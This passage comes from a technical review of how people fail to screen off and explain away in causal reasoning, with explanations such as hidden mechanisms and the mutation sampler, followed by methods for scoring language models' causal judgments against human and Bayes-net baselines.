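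Adding more known variables between the two in question doesn't seem to reduce the error either. In a 2016 study, Rehder taught 96 students systems of five variables. In one system, a common cause had two direct effects, and each of those had its own effect. When students knew that the common cause was present, they rated one of its direct effects about 15 points more likely if the other was present. The violation of independence was about as large for the two variables at the far ends of the system, even when students knew the states of all three variables between them. If people treated each known variable as blocking most but not all of the information passing through it, the violation should have shrunk with distance.

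The table puts the main results on a common scale. *Do people reason rationally about causally related events?* (Rottman and Hastie, 2016) appears to include the 51-person study above as its first experiment, so only its second experiment has a separate row. The table also includes an experiment by Park and Sloman (2013), in which the size of the violation depended on the judgment.

| Study | How people learned the system | Variables compared | MV |
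|---|---|---|---|
| Rehder and Waldmann, 2017 | Description, data or both | Two effects, cause known | .06 to .18 |
| Rehder, 2016 | Description and diagram | Two effects, cause known | .15 |
| Rottman and Hastie, 2015 | Diagram and cases | Ends of a chain, middle link known | .19 |
| Rottman and Hastie, 2015 | Diagram and cases | Two effects, cause known | .12 |
| Rottman and Hastie, 2016, second experiment | Diagram and cases | Screened-off variables | .13 |
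| Park and Sloman, 2013 | Experience of cases | Screened-off variables | −.01 to .21 |
| Derringer and Rottman, 2018 | Cases only | Screened-off features | .20, after subtracting a correct difference of .03 |
| Rehder and Waldmann, 2017 | Description | Two causes, effect unknown | About .09 |
| Rottman and Hastie, 2015 | Diagram and cases | Two causes, effect unknown | .01 |

The evidence that people fail to screen off is strong. Several research groups have found it with different materials and ways of answering, including in studies that paid people for correct answers and controlled for what they already believed. But the error is modest, rarely more than about .2, and Park and Sloman's near-zero results suggest that it depends partly on how people think the causes work.

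Results also differ between experiments when the shared cause or middle link is absent. Participants in the second time-pressure experiment showed no reliable violation of the Markov condition in that case, but students in Rehder's 2025 experiment violated it whether the shared cause was present or absent.

Results are less consistent for two independent causes whose effect is unknown. Rehder and Waldmann's students treated the causes as related, as did participants in the time-pressure experiments. Rottman and Hastie's participants did not when the variables could only be high or low, giving average answers of .52 and .51 where both should have been .50. When the variables were numbers, participants made a clear error, raising their estimate of one cause by about .23 to .48 points for each extra point of the other. A tester should therefore not expect every human group to make this error.

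### Explaining away is weak, absent or reversed

People explained away too little in all of the learning experiments. Weak explaining away is not always an error, but in these experiments the cases determine the correct amount.

| Study | Correct EA | Average EA |
|---|---|---|
| Rehder and Waldmann, 2017, two conditions | .46 | .15 and .25 |
| Rottman and Hastie, 2015 | .40 | −.01 |
| Rottman and Hastie, 2016, second experiment | .67 | .17 |
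| Derringer and Rottman, first common-effect data set | .35 | .09 |
| *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, first experiment | .40 | −.04 |

The best of these averages is a little over half the correct amount. The two slightly negative values are too close to zero to show a real reversal, and the .09 was not statistically different from zero. Derringer and Rottman also tested a second common-effect data set, in which explaining away should have been .46, and again found no reliable effect.

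In some comparisons, people's estimates move in the wrong direction. In Rottman and Hastie's first study, learning that the second cause was present raised the average estimate of the first from .59 to .70, when it should have fallen from .71 to .60. Ruling out the second cause also raised the estimate, to .69, which is the right direction. People may stay near .50 when they lack a piece of information, which is a simpler explanation than that they understand half of explaining away. Comparing "present" directly with "absent", as EA does, avoids this problem.

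Rottman and Hastie regarded Rehder's 2014 experiments as the strongest evidence then available on explaining away. Participants in those experiments chose which of two cases was more likely to have a particular cause. Their choices showed either no clear preference or a tendency opposite to explaining away. Such choices show which case people favored but not how strongly they favored it.

People are better at explaining away when the variables are numbers. In Rottman and Hastie's second study, with the effect held fixed, each extra point on one cause should have lowered the estimate of the other by .80 points. The confidence interval for people's adjustment ran from .14 to .42 points, so the adjustment was clearly in the right direction but at best about half the correct size. People may find it easier to see that two numbers must balance than why one illness makes another less likely.

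The rich-get-richer bias would reduce explaining away, because a second cause makes the first seem more likely when it should seem less likely. A weak bias would leave some explaining away, and a strong one would cancel or reverse it. The bias cannot be a fixed amount that people add to every judgment, because Rottman and Hastie's participants showed Markov violations of .12 to .19 in the chain and common cause structures, but their explaining away was .41 too low.

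Some of the shortfall may come from conservatism, a tendency to answer too close to 50%. In their 2014 review, *Reasoning about causal relationships*, Rottman and Hastie concluded that people's answers generally fall between 50% and the correct probability. In the first time-pressure experiment, answers were on average 4.9 points too close to 50%. Suppose a person moves every answer halfway towards .50. Correct answers of .60 and 1.00 become .55 and .75, and EA falls from .40 to .20. If both correct answers are .75, they both become .625 and MV stays at zero. Conservatism can therefore weaken explaining away, but it can't reverse it or produce a Markov violation by itself.

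Derringer and Rottman found that difficulty depended on the combination of causal structure and question, so the larger shortfalls in EA don't necessarily mean that common effects are especially hard to understand. They compared questions whose correct answers were equally far from .50. When both known features were present, people did better on the chain or common-cause data. When the middle feature was present and the outer one absent, they did better on the common-effect data, where their average answer was .62 and the correct answer was .82. On the chain or common-cause data, the average was .52 and the correct answer was .80.

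Overall, the evidence that people explain away too little is about as strong as the evidence that they fail to screen off, but the evidence that they typically reverse explaining away is much weaker.

### What people get right

People do pay attention to the direction of causation. If they ignored it, they would treat a common cause and a common effect alike. In Rehder and Waldmann's experiments, when students knew that a common cause was present, the presence of one effect raised their estimate that the other was present. When they knew that a common effect was present, the presence of one cause lowered their estimate for the other. Students clearly distinguished the two structures, although the first estimate should not have risen and the second should have fallen further.

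People also screen off to some extent. In Rehder's five-variable experiment, when students didn't know the state of the common cause, the presence of one effect raised their rating of the other by 29 points. Some increase is correct in that case, because one effect is evidence of the cause and so of the other effect. Once students knew that the cause was present, the difference fell to about 15 points, roughly halfway to the correct answer of zero.

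People usually expect an effect to be more likely when more of its causes are present. In Derringer and Rottman's first common-effect data set, the average judged probability of the effect rose from .63 with one known cause to .69 with both, while the correct values were .77 and .89. In the second data set, the average fell from .76 to .72, but both causes occurred together in only one of the 57 microbes, so participants had little to learn from. The rich-get-richer bias would also produce a rise, so a rise is weak evidence that someone understands causes.

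People also adjust to the strength of causal links. Rottman and Hastie repeated their first study with more extreme probabilities and found that participants' answers changed with the cases they had seen. Explaining away improved but was still too weak, and the Markov violations remained.

### What averages hide

A group's average error doesn't show how many people made the error. If the correct amount of explaining away (EA) is .40 and a group averages .10, everyone may be explaining away a little, or a quarter of the group may be giving perfect answers while the rest ignore the second cause.

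Rottman and Hastie looked for this in their first study by comparing each person's answers when the irrelevant variable was present and when it was absent. Of the 51 participants, 44 gave higher answers on average when it was present. The difference was statistically significant for 19 of them, even though each comparison used only 12 answers. Chance alone would have produced one or two significant differences in that direction. The other seven participants gave lower answers on average when the variable was present, but none of their differences were significant. A tendency towards Markov violations therefore seems common, though the data can't establish it for each person.

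Large errors are less evenly spread among people. In Rehder's 2014 experiments, about a quarter of the participants made about 60% of the errors that fit the rich-get-richer pattern. Both findings could be true if most people lean slightly towards the error and a minority make it often.

People also differ in explaining away. In Rottman and Hastie's study with numbers, the typical participant lowered the estimate of one cause by .44 points for each extra point of the other. The correct amount was .80, and only 5 of the 50 participants lowered it by more than that. Derringer and Rottman found that answers to many questions clustered at 0, .5 and 1. In their second common-effect data set, the correct probability of one cause given the effect and the other cause was .17, but answers clustered at 0 and 1. Apparently, some participants had concluded that one cause ruled out the other, and others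 that the two occurred together.

The choice of whom to include also affects the average. The time-pressure experiments excluded anyone whose answers were off by more than 18 points on average, which is the error someone would make by answering 50% to every question. This removed 15 of 41 people from the first experiment and 20 of 37 from the second. The people who remained still violated the Markov condition and failed to explain away, so these errors can't all come from participants who misunderstood or ignored the task. But the results describe only people who did reasonably well overall, and a human baseline that included everyone could be quite different.

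## Why do people make these mistakes?

Psychologists have suggested that people add unstated details to the causal story, reason by association, misread the question, or judge from a handful of imagined cases. The last explanation covers the widest range of results, though unstated details probably explain part of the error in many everyday stories.

### Hidden mechanisms

People who commit a Markov violation may be reasoning correctly about a more detailed story than the one the experimenter has in mind. Suppose a virus causes fever and cough, each with probability .80, and nothing else causes either. Suppose also that 5% of patients have taken a drug that stops the virus from causing any symptoms, but the experimenter's story leaves this out. A patient with the virus and a cough can't have taken the drug, so the chance of fever is .80. If a patient with the virus has no cough, the drug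 may be the reason, and the chance of fever falls to .63. Someone who correctly allows for the drug would therefore show an MV of .17, about as large as in many experiments.

The drug in this example is a shared disabler, which can block both causal links at once. The example also reproduces an asymmetry in people's answers. When we don't know whether the patient is coughing, the chance of fever is .76. Learning that the cough is absent lowers that chance by .13, while learning that it is present raises it by only .04.

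Park and Sloman tested this kind of explanation in *Mechanistic beliefs determine adherence to the Markov property in causal reasoning* (2013). In three experiments, they varied whether the links in a common cause or a chain worked through the same mechanism or different ones. People violated the screening-off rule more often when the mechanisms were the same. This held whether people read about the system or observed it, and across different ways of learning about the mechanisms. If two links share a mechanism, whatever breaks one is likely to break the other, so it is reasonable to treat one effect as informative about the other.

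Mayrhofer and Waldmann (2015), in *Agents and Causes*, found that the size of the violation also depends on which variable people see as the agent, even when the arrows in the causal graph are the same. Suppose a message should pass from one person to two others, and one of them doesn't get it. If the sender is the active party, people naturally suspect that the sender failed, in which case the other receiver probably didn't get it either. If each receiver has to fetch the message, one receiver's failure is little evidence that the other failed.

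But hidden mechanisms can't explain all the errors. Rehder points out in "Beyond Markov" that a shared disabler doesn't explain why people treat two independent causes as related, because no common source has links to them that a disabler could break. A shared disabler may explain why this error is about twice as large for two effects of one cause.

A shared disabler also has nothing to disable when the common cause is absent. Yet students in *Testing a Process Model of Causal Reasoning With Inhibitory Causal Links* (Rehder and Davis, 2021) made a large error when they knew that the common cause was absent. They gave one effect an average probability of 38.8% when the other effect was present and 17.5% when it was absent.

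The errors also persist when experimenters swap which values are causally related, or call the variables "A" and "B" so that people have no relevant knowledge to add. Davis and Rehder (2020), in *A Process Model of Causal Reasoning*, also object that each error needs its own hidden detail. Common causes need disablers, common effects need causes that work only together, and errors about interventions need interventions that don't fully work. Any one of these details may be true of a particular story, but a single explanation for all the errors would be more convincing.

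### Association

People may also expect causally connected things to go together, regardless of which causes which. Rehder and Waldmann describe their rich-get-richer principle as an associative bias of this kind. Some people seem to rely on association almost entirely. According to Davis and Rehder, a substantial minority of participants in Rehder's 2014 experiments treated common-cause and common-effect structures alike and made many Markov violations. Most people distinguish the two, so if they use association, they must combine it with causal reasoning.

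A dual-process account combines the two, with association giving a quick answer that slower causal reasoning sometimes corrects. Davis and Rehder cite some support for this from a study by Trueblood and colleagues (2017), in which people who did worse on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, made more causal errors. But if association were only a quick first response, hurrying people should increase the violations and asking them to explain their answers should reduce them. The experiments on deadlines and explanations found neither effect. Rehder concluded in 2014 that associative answers sometimes come from deliberate thinking.

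Association can also mean that information spreads between neighbouring variables and leaks past the ones that should block it. In "Beyond Markov", Rehder turned this idea into a "leaky gate" model and compared it with a "dual prototype" model. Both start with the correct probability of every possible state of the system, raise the probability of some states, and rescale the total to 1. The leaky gate model raises the probability of states in which three neighbouring variables are all present or all absent. The dual prototype model raises the probability of only two states, the one in which all variables are present and the one in which all are absent.

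With only three variables, the models are identical. For example, suppose a virus has a base rate of .50 and causes fever and cough, each with a strength of .67 and a leak of .33. A patient with the virus has a fever with probability 1 − .67 × .33, or .78, with or without a cough. In Rehder's illustration, the favoured states become about 2.1 times as likely relative to the others. This raises the probability of fever to .88 if the patient also has a cough but leaves it at .78 if not, a Markov violation of .10.

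The models make different predictions for larger systems. The leaky gate model predicts that violations shrink with distance, but they did not in Rehder's five-variable experiment. The dual prototype model also came closer to the students' answers overall. Rehder compared the models by AIC, a measure of misfit that penalises extra adjustable numbers, so lower scores are better. For the common cause, the dual prototype model scored 75.4, the correct model 90.0 and the leaky gate model 92.0. For the common effect, the scores in the same order were 63.4, 77.1 and 70.8. People apparently expect the whole system to be in one of two typical states. The dual prototype model describes this expectation but doesn't explain where it comes from.

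### Misreading the question

A person asked "How likely is fever, given the virus and a cough?" might instead estimate how likely a patient is to have all three. In the example above, that joint probability is .30, and the joint probability of the virus and fever without a cough is .09. Someone who gave joint probabilities in place of conditional ones would therefore seem to commit a Markov violation of about .22. With a common effect that has the same base rates, strengths and leak, the same confusion would slightly reverse explaining away, because the probability of the effect occurring with both causes is .23 and the probability of it occurring with only one particular cause is .19.

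People's answers are too high overall for most people to be giving joint probabilities. When both links were generative, the students in Rehder and Davis's study gave one effect average probabilities of 90.0% and 72.5% with the cause present, depending on whether the other effect was present, and 38.8% and 17.5% with the cause absent. If these were joint probabilities, they would describe four mutually exclusive outcomes and could total at most 100%, but they add up to 219%.

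Occasional misreading is harder to rule out, but it would have little effect. If one answer in ten were a joint probability, the violation in the example would grow by only about .02. Kolvoort, Davis and colleagues (2025) studied why people answer equivalent questions differently. Rehder reports that, in their study, the mutation sampler explained this variability better than misreading or unsteady movements of the response marker did.

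### The mutation sampler

The mutation sampler is Davis and Rehder's model of how people might reach an approximate answer without doing the full calculation. It assumes that people imagine specific cases, such as a patient with the virus and a fever but no cough, and change one detail at a time:

1. Start from a typical state. If all the links are generative, this is either the state with every variable present or the state with every variable absent, each chosen half the time.
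2. Pick one variable at random and imagine switching it from present to absent, or the reverse.
3. Divide the probability of the new state by the probability of the current one. If the ratio is 1 or more, move to the new state. If it is less than 1, move with a probability equal to the ratio. Otherwise stay, and count the current state again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times.
5. Among the counted cases that match the known facts, find the share in which the variable in question is present.

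Suppose a run for the virus example starts with the virus, fever and cough all present, and the first proposal is to remove the cough. Given the virus, the probability of no cough is .22 and that of a cough is .78, so the ratio is .28. The sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1 and moves if it is below the ratio. If the number is .15, the run moves to a patient with the virus and a fever but no cough.

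The next proposal is to remove the virus. Fever without a cough has a probability of .33 × .67 = .221 if there is no virus and .779 × .221 = .172 if there is. The base rates are equal and cancel out, so the ratio is .221 / .172, or 1.28, and the run moves to a patient with only a fever. The third proposal is to add a cough, with a ratio of .33 / .67, or .49. This time the random number is .80, which is higher than the ratio, so the run stays where it is and counts the fever-only patient twice.

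This run has four samples, including the starting state. Only one is a patient with the virus and no cough, and that patient has a fever, so the estimated probability of fever in such patients is 100%. A different run might include no such patient, in which case the model's estimate is 50%.

Each step only compares two similar cases, so a person with limited time and memory could plausibly use the procedure. Over a very long run, the counts would match the correct probabilities, but a short run stays too close to where it began, so it counts too many cases in which everything is present or everything is absent.

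The table shows this effect, calculated from the expected number of visits to each state. In the common-effect case, a virus and a bacterium can each cause fever, with the same base rates, strengths and leak as before. EA and MV are calculated from unrounded probabilities.

| Judgment | 4 samples | 8 samples | Unlimited samples (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause: fever, given virus and cough | .88 | .83 | .78 |
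| Common cause: fever, given virus and no cough | .76 | .77 | .78 |
| MV for the two effects | .12 | .06 | 0 |
| Common effect: virus, given fever and bacterium | .69 | .61 | .54 |
| Common effect: virus, given fever and no bacterium | .65 | .67 | .70 |
| EA | −.05 | .06 | .16 |
| MV for the two causes, fever unknown | .33 | .18 | 0 |

A single bias therefore produces both main human errors. The extra cases in which everything is present make a cough look like evidence of fever even when the virus is known to be present. When two causes share an effect, the extra cases contain both causes, which weakens explaining away and can reverse it if the run is very short.

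### How well the sampler fits

Davis and Rehder fitted the sampler to the answers of 690 people in 19 experimental conditions. By AIC, it fit better than the correct model in all 19, and it fit most participants better in 16. They also removed the sampler's assumptions one by one. Starting from random states instead of typical ones worsened the average AIC from 5,304.7 to 5,452.0, close to the correct model's 5,506.6. Letting the sampler jump to any state, instead of changing one variable at a time, worsened it only to 5,333.8. The evidence for starting from typical states is therefore much stronger than the evidence for changing one variable at a time.

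The same bias appeared in a task without probability questions. Davis and Rehder asked 120 students to distribute 50 pennies among the eight possible states of a three-variable system to show how often they would expect each state. The students distributed the pennies as if two independent causes were related, and as if two effects were related even when their cause was known. The sampler had a better (lower) AIC than the correct model for the common effect (793.4 against 993.2) but a worse one for the common cause (914.4 against 805.4). For the common cause, the sampler fit slightly better, but not by enough to offset the penalty for its extra adjustable parameter.

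The number of samples is harder to interpret. Davis and Rehder treat it as a measure of mental capacity, but in Rehder and Waldmann's data the best-fitting average was 6.2 for the common cause and 17.9 for the common effect. Reversing the causal arrows shouldn't nearly triple the capacity of students from the same kind of group. The common-effect average may be higher because a run of eight samples produces a violation of .18 between two causes, as the table shows. That is about twice what the common-effect students showed, so matching them takes longer runs.

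The evidence on time pressure is a more serious problem. People in a hurry should take fewer samples and commit larger Markov violations. Davis and Rehder acknowledge that Rehder's 2014 experiments showed no such effect, and suggest that the task was unusually complex or the deadline too generous. But the later time-pressure experiments didn't show larger violations either. People may take only a few samples however long they have, but that is a different claim from saying they run out of time.

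### Predictions about inhibitory links

The sampler has also predicted results that nobody had looked for. Suppose the virus causes fever but suppresses appetite. The typical states are then a patient with the virus and a fever who isn't hungry, and a hungry patient with no virus or fever. Starting from these states makes fever and hunger seem to exclude each other, even among patients known to have the virus, so MV should become negative.

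Rehder and Davis tested this with 72 students, divided among four versions of a common cause. In one version of the economics story, an inhibitory link was that low interest rates prevent high retirement savings because people worry less about the future. When one link was generative and the other inhibitory, students judged one effect less likely if the other was present, as the sampler predicts. When both links were inhibitory, the violation was positive again, but smaller. Rehder (2024) extended the test to chains and common effects in *Extending a Rational Process Model of Causal Reasoning*. Violations were negative in every structure that mixed the two kinds of link, and positive when all the links were inhibitory.

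These results contradict the rich-get-richer bias as Rehder and Waldmann described it, because the presence of one variable now made another seem less likely. They also contradict a similar proposal by Rottman and Hastie, in which a variable seems more likely the more the present variables outnumber the absent ones. But they don't rule out hidden mechanisms. If a patient with the virus is still hungry, a drug may have disabled the virus, which makes a fever less likely too. So a shared disabler can also reverse the sign of the violation, at least when the cause is present.

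Rehder's 2025 experiment separates these explanations better. In its four-variable system, one cause has two effects, and both effects cause a fourth variable. For example, low interest rates cause small trade deficits and high retirement savings, and each of these affects job mobility. Someone who knows the interest rates but nothing about job mobility should treat deficits and savings as independent, whether each one raises or lowers job mobility.

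If all four links are generative, the typical states are again those with everything present or everything absent, so the sampler predicts a positive violation. If high savings prevent high job mobility instead of causing it, no state fits all four links, because low interest rates should raise job mobility through deficits and lower it through savings. With no typical state to start from, the sampler starts at random, and the violation should disappear.

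Half of the 112 students learned the version with four generative links. On average, they judged one middle variable 9.6 points more likely when the other was present, a clear positive violation. The other half learned one of two versions in which one of the two final links was inhibitory. In each of these versions, the average difference was only about 2.5 points in size and was not statistically significant. A shared disabler of the first two links should have had the same effect in all three versions, because those links stayed the same.

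A difference can exist without being statistically significant. Rehder's Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect, favoured no effect by at least a little under 3 to 1, which is modest support. In both inhibitory versions, the sampler with random starts had an AIC only 0.3 better than the sampler with typical starts, and the correct model scored better than either. This is unsurprising, because a sampler that starts at random approximates the correct model and has an extra adjustable number. The experiment is good evidence for typical states but provides little evidence about whether people sample, because the dual prototype model would predict the same averages if it favoured the same typical states.

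### The spread of answers

The variability of people's answers is better evidence for sampling. A person who calculated from a fixed set of probabilities should give the same answer to the same question every time, apart from slips. In the sampler, each answer comes from a new random run, so the same person can answer .60 one time and .85 the next.

Kolvoort, Temme and van Maanen (2023), in *The Bayesian Mutation Sampler Explains Distributions of Causal Judgments*, found that the spread of answers predicted by the original sampler doesn't match the spread of people's answers. With about 12 samples, close to the average in Davis and Rehder's fits, the sampler predicts clusters at 0%, 50% and 100%. People do often answer 50%, which the model gives when a run contains no relevant case. But they tend to avoid 0% and 100%, which the model gives whenever all the relevant cases in a run agree. Davis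 and Rehder had matched the spread in Rottman and Hastie's data more closely, but only by assuming 36 samples.

Kolvoort and colleagues solve this by combining the sampled cases with a prior, a general expectation people have before they imagine any cases. For instance, a person might begin as if they had already seen one patient with a fever and one without. If only one of the patients they then imagine is relevant, and that patient has a fever, their estimate is 2 out of 3 instead of 100%. The revised model explains the rarity of extreme answers, the cluster at 50%, and people's moderate conservatism.

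### Are the violations errors?

In the sampler, a Markov violation is an error, but it may come from a sensible method. Davis and Rehder generated 360,000 random systems of five variables and ran the sampler for eight samples on each, starting from either a typical or a random state. The typical start came closer to the correct probabilities about 55% of the time. Its advantage was largest when there were many strong links, but it did worse than a random start when there were a few strong ones. People who begin with typical cases may therefore be slightly more accurate overall, even though they make predictable mistakes about independence.

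This defence is weaker for the small systems in most experiments, because three binary variables have only eight states and some participants had a diagram and no deadline. A shortcut that helps with complicated systems can give a wrong answer to a simple question. By contrast, when people assume a plausible disabler that the story left out, their answer is correct for the story they believe, and the experimenter has shown only that the story was incomplete.

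### What the explanations imply for language models

Language models are trained on text about the same viruses and economies that people read about, so they could also add hidden mechanisms to a story. If they do, their Markov violations should be larger when two links plausibly share a mechanism, and should shrink when the variables have invented names or the prompt states that the links fail independently. Extra computation shouldn't reduce the violations much, because the answers are already correct for a story that includes those mechanisms.

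If models reason by association, the violations should vary with how often the variables occur together in text and depend little on the direction of the arrows. A dual-process account would also predict fewer violations under chain-of-thought prompting than under direct prompting, although more deliberation hasn't reliably helped people. If a model instead misread the question and gave joint probabilities instead of conditional ones, its percentages for "fever" and "no fever" given the same facts would add up to less than 100.

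The mutation sampler is the hardest explanation to apply to language models, because it traces human errors to how few cases a person can imagine, and a language model has different limits. When prompted to answer directly, a model has little room to work through cases, but in written reasoning it can list all eight states of a three-variable system and calculate the exact answer. If its errors come from too little computation, they should fall sharply when it reasons in writing. But a model could also have learned the human pattern from its training text, and written reasoning might then repeat the error.

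A temperature above 0 can make a model's answers vary even if the model represents the causal system perfectly, so this variation isn't evidence of mental sampling either.

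## How are answers scored when no number is correct?

When a causal story gives no probabilities, researchers can compare a language model's answers with people's answers, with those of a causal Bayes net, or with each other. Each comparison is incomplete, and a model can score very well on one while making the error the test was meant to find.

### Rank correlation

The simplest score is Spearman's rank correlation. The researcher ranks the questions by people's average answers, ranks them again by the model's answers, and calculates how well the two orders agree. The result is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. *Reasoning Strategies and Robustness in Language Models* (Dettki, 2025) used it to compare more than 20 models with the 48 students who saw only the causal description in Rehder and Waldmann's common-effect experiment.

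The table shows invented answers to six questions about the fever example. The people in the table have an MV of .09 and an EA of .10, close to those students' averages.

| Judged probability (%) | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, neither infection present | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Virus, bacterium absent | 43 | 30 | 33 |
| Virus, bacterium present | 52 | 50 | 33 |
| Virus, fever and bacterium present | 58 | 60 | 38 |
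| Virus, fever present and bacterium absent | 68 | 60 | 64 |
| Fever, both infections present | 85 | 90 | 91 |

Model A exaggerates both human errors, with an MV of .20 and no explaining away. Model B gives the correct answers for the fever example, so it makes neither error. Yet both models have a rank correlation of .99 with people. Each gives the same answer to two questions that are next to each other in people's ranking, and the correlation is the same whichever pair is tied. The correlation comes mostly from large, easy differences, such as fever being more likely with two infections than with none.

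Rank correlation also ignores the distances between answers. It therefore can't detect conservatism, because moving every answer halfway towards 50 leaves the order unchanged.

A rank correlation compares only the order of the answers, which can also be an advantage. The students answered with a slider that started at 50, and Dettki and colleagues suspect that this kept their answers near the middle. Average answers spanned 66 points for the students and at least 78 for each of the four models in that study. A rank correlation doesn't penalize the models for this wider spread, which may arise because they typed a number instead of moving a slider.

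### Fitting a causal Bayes net

A second approach is to test whether any net with the stated arrows could have produced the answers. The researcher treats the numbers missing from the story as free parameters, which a computer program can adjust. For a common effect, these parameters are the leak, a base rate shared by both causes, and either one causal strength for both causes or one for each.

The program calculates the net's answer to every question, subtracts the person's or model's answer, squares the difference and adds up the squares. It then changes the parameters until the total is as small as possible. Squaring makes large misses count more, so one miss of 20 points adds as much as four misses of 10. Dettki's program repeated the search from several random starting points, because a single search can get stuck on a poor solution.

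The researcher must also choose how the causes combine. The usual alternative to the noisy-OR is the logistic rule:

P(E=1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w1 × C1 + w2 × C2 + w0)))

Here a cause counts as 1 if present and −1 if absent, w1 and w2 are the strengths of the two causes, and w0 covers everything else. For the students, the two rules give similar probabilities of the effect. The average logistic parameters give .23 with neither cause, .71 with one and .95 with both. The noisy-OR gives .24, .72 and .90.

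The noisy-OR and logistic rules give different probabilities when the effect is absent. With these parameters, the noisy-OR puts the probability of one cause at .29 whether or not the other is present. The logistic rule gives .29 if the other cause is absent and .15 if it is present. Lowering the estimate when the other cause is present is therefore correct under the logistic rule but an error under the noisy-OR.

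In the study of four models, Dettki and colleagues found that the logistic rule consistently fitted the answers better than the noisy-OR. Dettki later chose the noisy-OR, partly because its parameters are easier to interpret. It also matches the instructions better, since they state that each cause can produce the effect independently. But an error that appears under only one of the rules is weak evidence of bad reasoning.

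### Predicting a left-out question

With four adjustable parameters and only 11 questions, a net can fit some answers by accident. Researchers check for this by fitting the net to 10 questions and predicting the answer to the 11th, leaving out each question in turn. They score the predictions with R², which is 1 minus the sum of the squared prediction errors divided by the sum of the answers' squared distances from their average. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, zero means the net did no better than giving the average answer every time, and a negative value means it did worse.

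A high score means that the answers to different questions fit together, but the answers to any one question can still vary a lot. Dettki's calculation uses one predicted and one actual value per question, so it apparently leaves out this variation. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, scored .84 on the left-out questions, though its net had an ordinary R² of only .53. Predicting unseen answers should normally be harder than fitting known ones, so the two figures probably measure different things.

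Dettki also used the left-out score to choose between nets with one strength and nets with two. Using the same score to choose a net and to report the result makes that score look slightly too good. The study of four models avoided this by choosing with AIC.

### What a good fit leaves open

Dettki calls an agent's reasoning "normative" if some set of parameters describes its answers well. This tests whether the answers are consistent with the stated structure, and the parameters don't have to be sensible. Someone who thinks viruses almost never cause fever can pass by answering every question consistently with that belief.

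In an extreme case, a model could answer 50 to every question. A net with a base rate of .50, a leak of .50 and strengths of zero fits those answers perfectly, even though the zero strengths mean the model ignored the causal links. Researchers therefore need to check the fitted strengths as well as how closely the net fits.

A fitted net also can't show a Markov violation, because its MV is zero for any parameter values. If the answers contain a violation, it appears as two small differences between the answers and the net's predictions.

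A model that treats the causes as independent can still closely fit people's answers in the table. A noisy-OR with a leak of .25, strengths of .55 and a base rate of .475 comes within 5 points of all six answers, with an R² of .97. It gives 47.5 for both questions about the virus without news of fever, where people answered 43 and 52. The real students scored .94 on left-out questions, even though they treated independent causes as related. So researchers have to calculate MV from the answers themselves.

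They can also fit a rival model that can violate the Markov condition. When Dettki and colleagues fitted the mutation sampler to the students' answers, the average AIC improved from 114.4 for the best net to 113.0. The gain is small, but it suggests a pattern in the errors that the net can't reproduce.

### Rule-following and the right amount of explaining away

Recent work summarizes a fitted noisy-OR with an index of rule-following, which equals the average causal strength minus the leak and runs from −1 to 1. Dettki and colleagues call it background-adjusted causal strength, and Dettki's thesis uses the name leak-adjusted determinacy. A value near 1 means the agent treats the stated causes as almost certain to produce the effect and other causes as almost irrelevant. The students' fitted net has strengths of .63 and a leak of .24, so their index is .39.

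A high index is not necessarily good, because a task may call for uncertainty about unobserved causes, as Dettki notes. Very different beliefs can also have the same index, as the table shows.

| | Base rate | Strengths | Leak | Index | EA implied by the net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain links, no leak | .33 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | .67 |
| Weak links, no leak | .33 | .47 | 0 | .47 | .57 |
| Fever example | .33 | .67 | .20 | .47 | .27 |
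| Strong links, large leak | .33 | .97 | .50 | .47 | .16 |
| Net fitted to the students | .53 | .63 | .24 | .39 | .19 |

The last column also shows why more explaining away isn't automatically better. If the links are certain and there is no leak, a feverish patient without the bacterium must have the virus, so the probability of the virus is 1. If the patient has the bacterium, the fever is no evidence of the virus, so the probability of the virus is its base rate. EA is therefore 1 minus the base rate, or .67 here. With the weaker links of the fever example, EA is .27. Both values are correct for their parameters, and someone who believed the fever example's numbers but showed an EA of .67 would be explaining away far too much.

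Researchers should judge an agent's EA against the amount that the agent's own fitted net implies. The students' net implies .19, but their answers gave .10, so they explained away about half as much as their other beliefs required. The average logistic parameters imply about .18, so the shortfall doesn't depend on the noisy-OR. A model whose net implies .50 but whose answers give .30 would explain away three times as much as the students, yet its shortfall would be larger (.20 versus .09).

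This comparison is partly circular because the net is fitted to the same answers used to calculate EA, and those answers pull the net's EA towards the observed EA. Leaving out one question at a time doesn't fix this, since the other question in the EA calculation stays in. A stricter test leaves out every question that mentions the effect as present and fits the net to the rest.

For example, the answer that the invented people in the first table give for fever with neither infection sets the leak at .25. Their answer for fever with both infections then gives strengths of about .55, and the midpoint of 43 and 52 gives a base rate of .475. These values imply an EA of .17, but the people's two remaining answers give an EA of .10.

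The fitted net must also combine the causes the way the agent does. If the agent believes that the causes strengthen each other, a net without an interaction between them will predict too much explaining away.

### Why the sign of a Markov violation matters

Suppose one model raises its estimate of the virus by 10 points when the bacterium is present, and another lowers it by 10. The first makes the human error, while the second makes the opposite error, as if the two infections tended to exclude each other. The study of more than 20 models used the absolute value of MV, which would give both models a score of .10. In the earlier study, GPT-4o did show a small violation in the opposite direction to people's.

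A negative MV may also come from a reasonable assumption. Dettki gives the example of rain and a sprinkler as two causes of wet grass. They are independent if the sprinkler runs on a timer, but someone who assumes that it switches off in the rain will judge it less likely to be on when it rains. The sign of the MV helps a researcher find out which assumption an agent has added to the story.

Absolute values also turn noise into apparent bias. Suppose a model has no violation on average, but each answer varies with a standard deviation of 5 points. The difference between two answers then has a standard deviation of about 7 points and an average absolute size of 5.6. A single pair would exceed Dettki's threshold of .05 nearly half the time. Signed differences average out to zero over many repetitions, but they can also cancel if a model makes opposite errors in different stories, so researchers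 should report the signed MV for each story before averaging.

### Comparing whole distributions

Averages can hide how the answers are distributed. If half of a group answers 20 and the other half 80, the average is 50, though nobody gave that answer. This matters for causal judgments. Kolvoort and colleagues found that the distributions of these judgments tend not to follow a normal curve and often don't centre on the correct answer.

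Earth mover's distance, also called Wasserstein distance, measures how far one set of answers would have to move to match another. If both sets have the same number of answers, the researcher sorts each set from lowest to highest, pairs the answers in order and averages the gaps. Suppose four people answer 20, 20, 80 and 80. A model that answers 50 four times has the same average as the people but a distance of 30. A model that answers 30, 30, 90 and 90 has an average 10 points higher than theirs but a distance of only 10.

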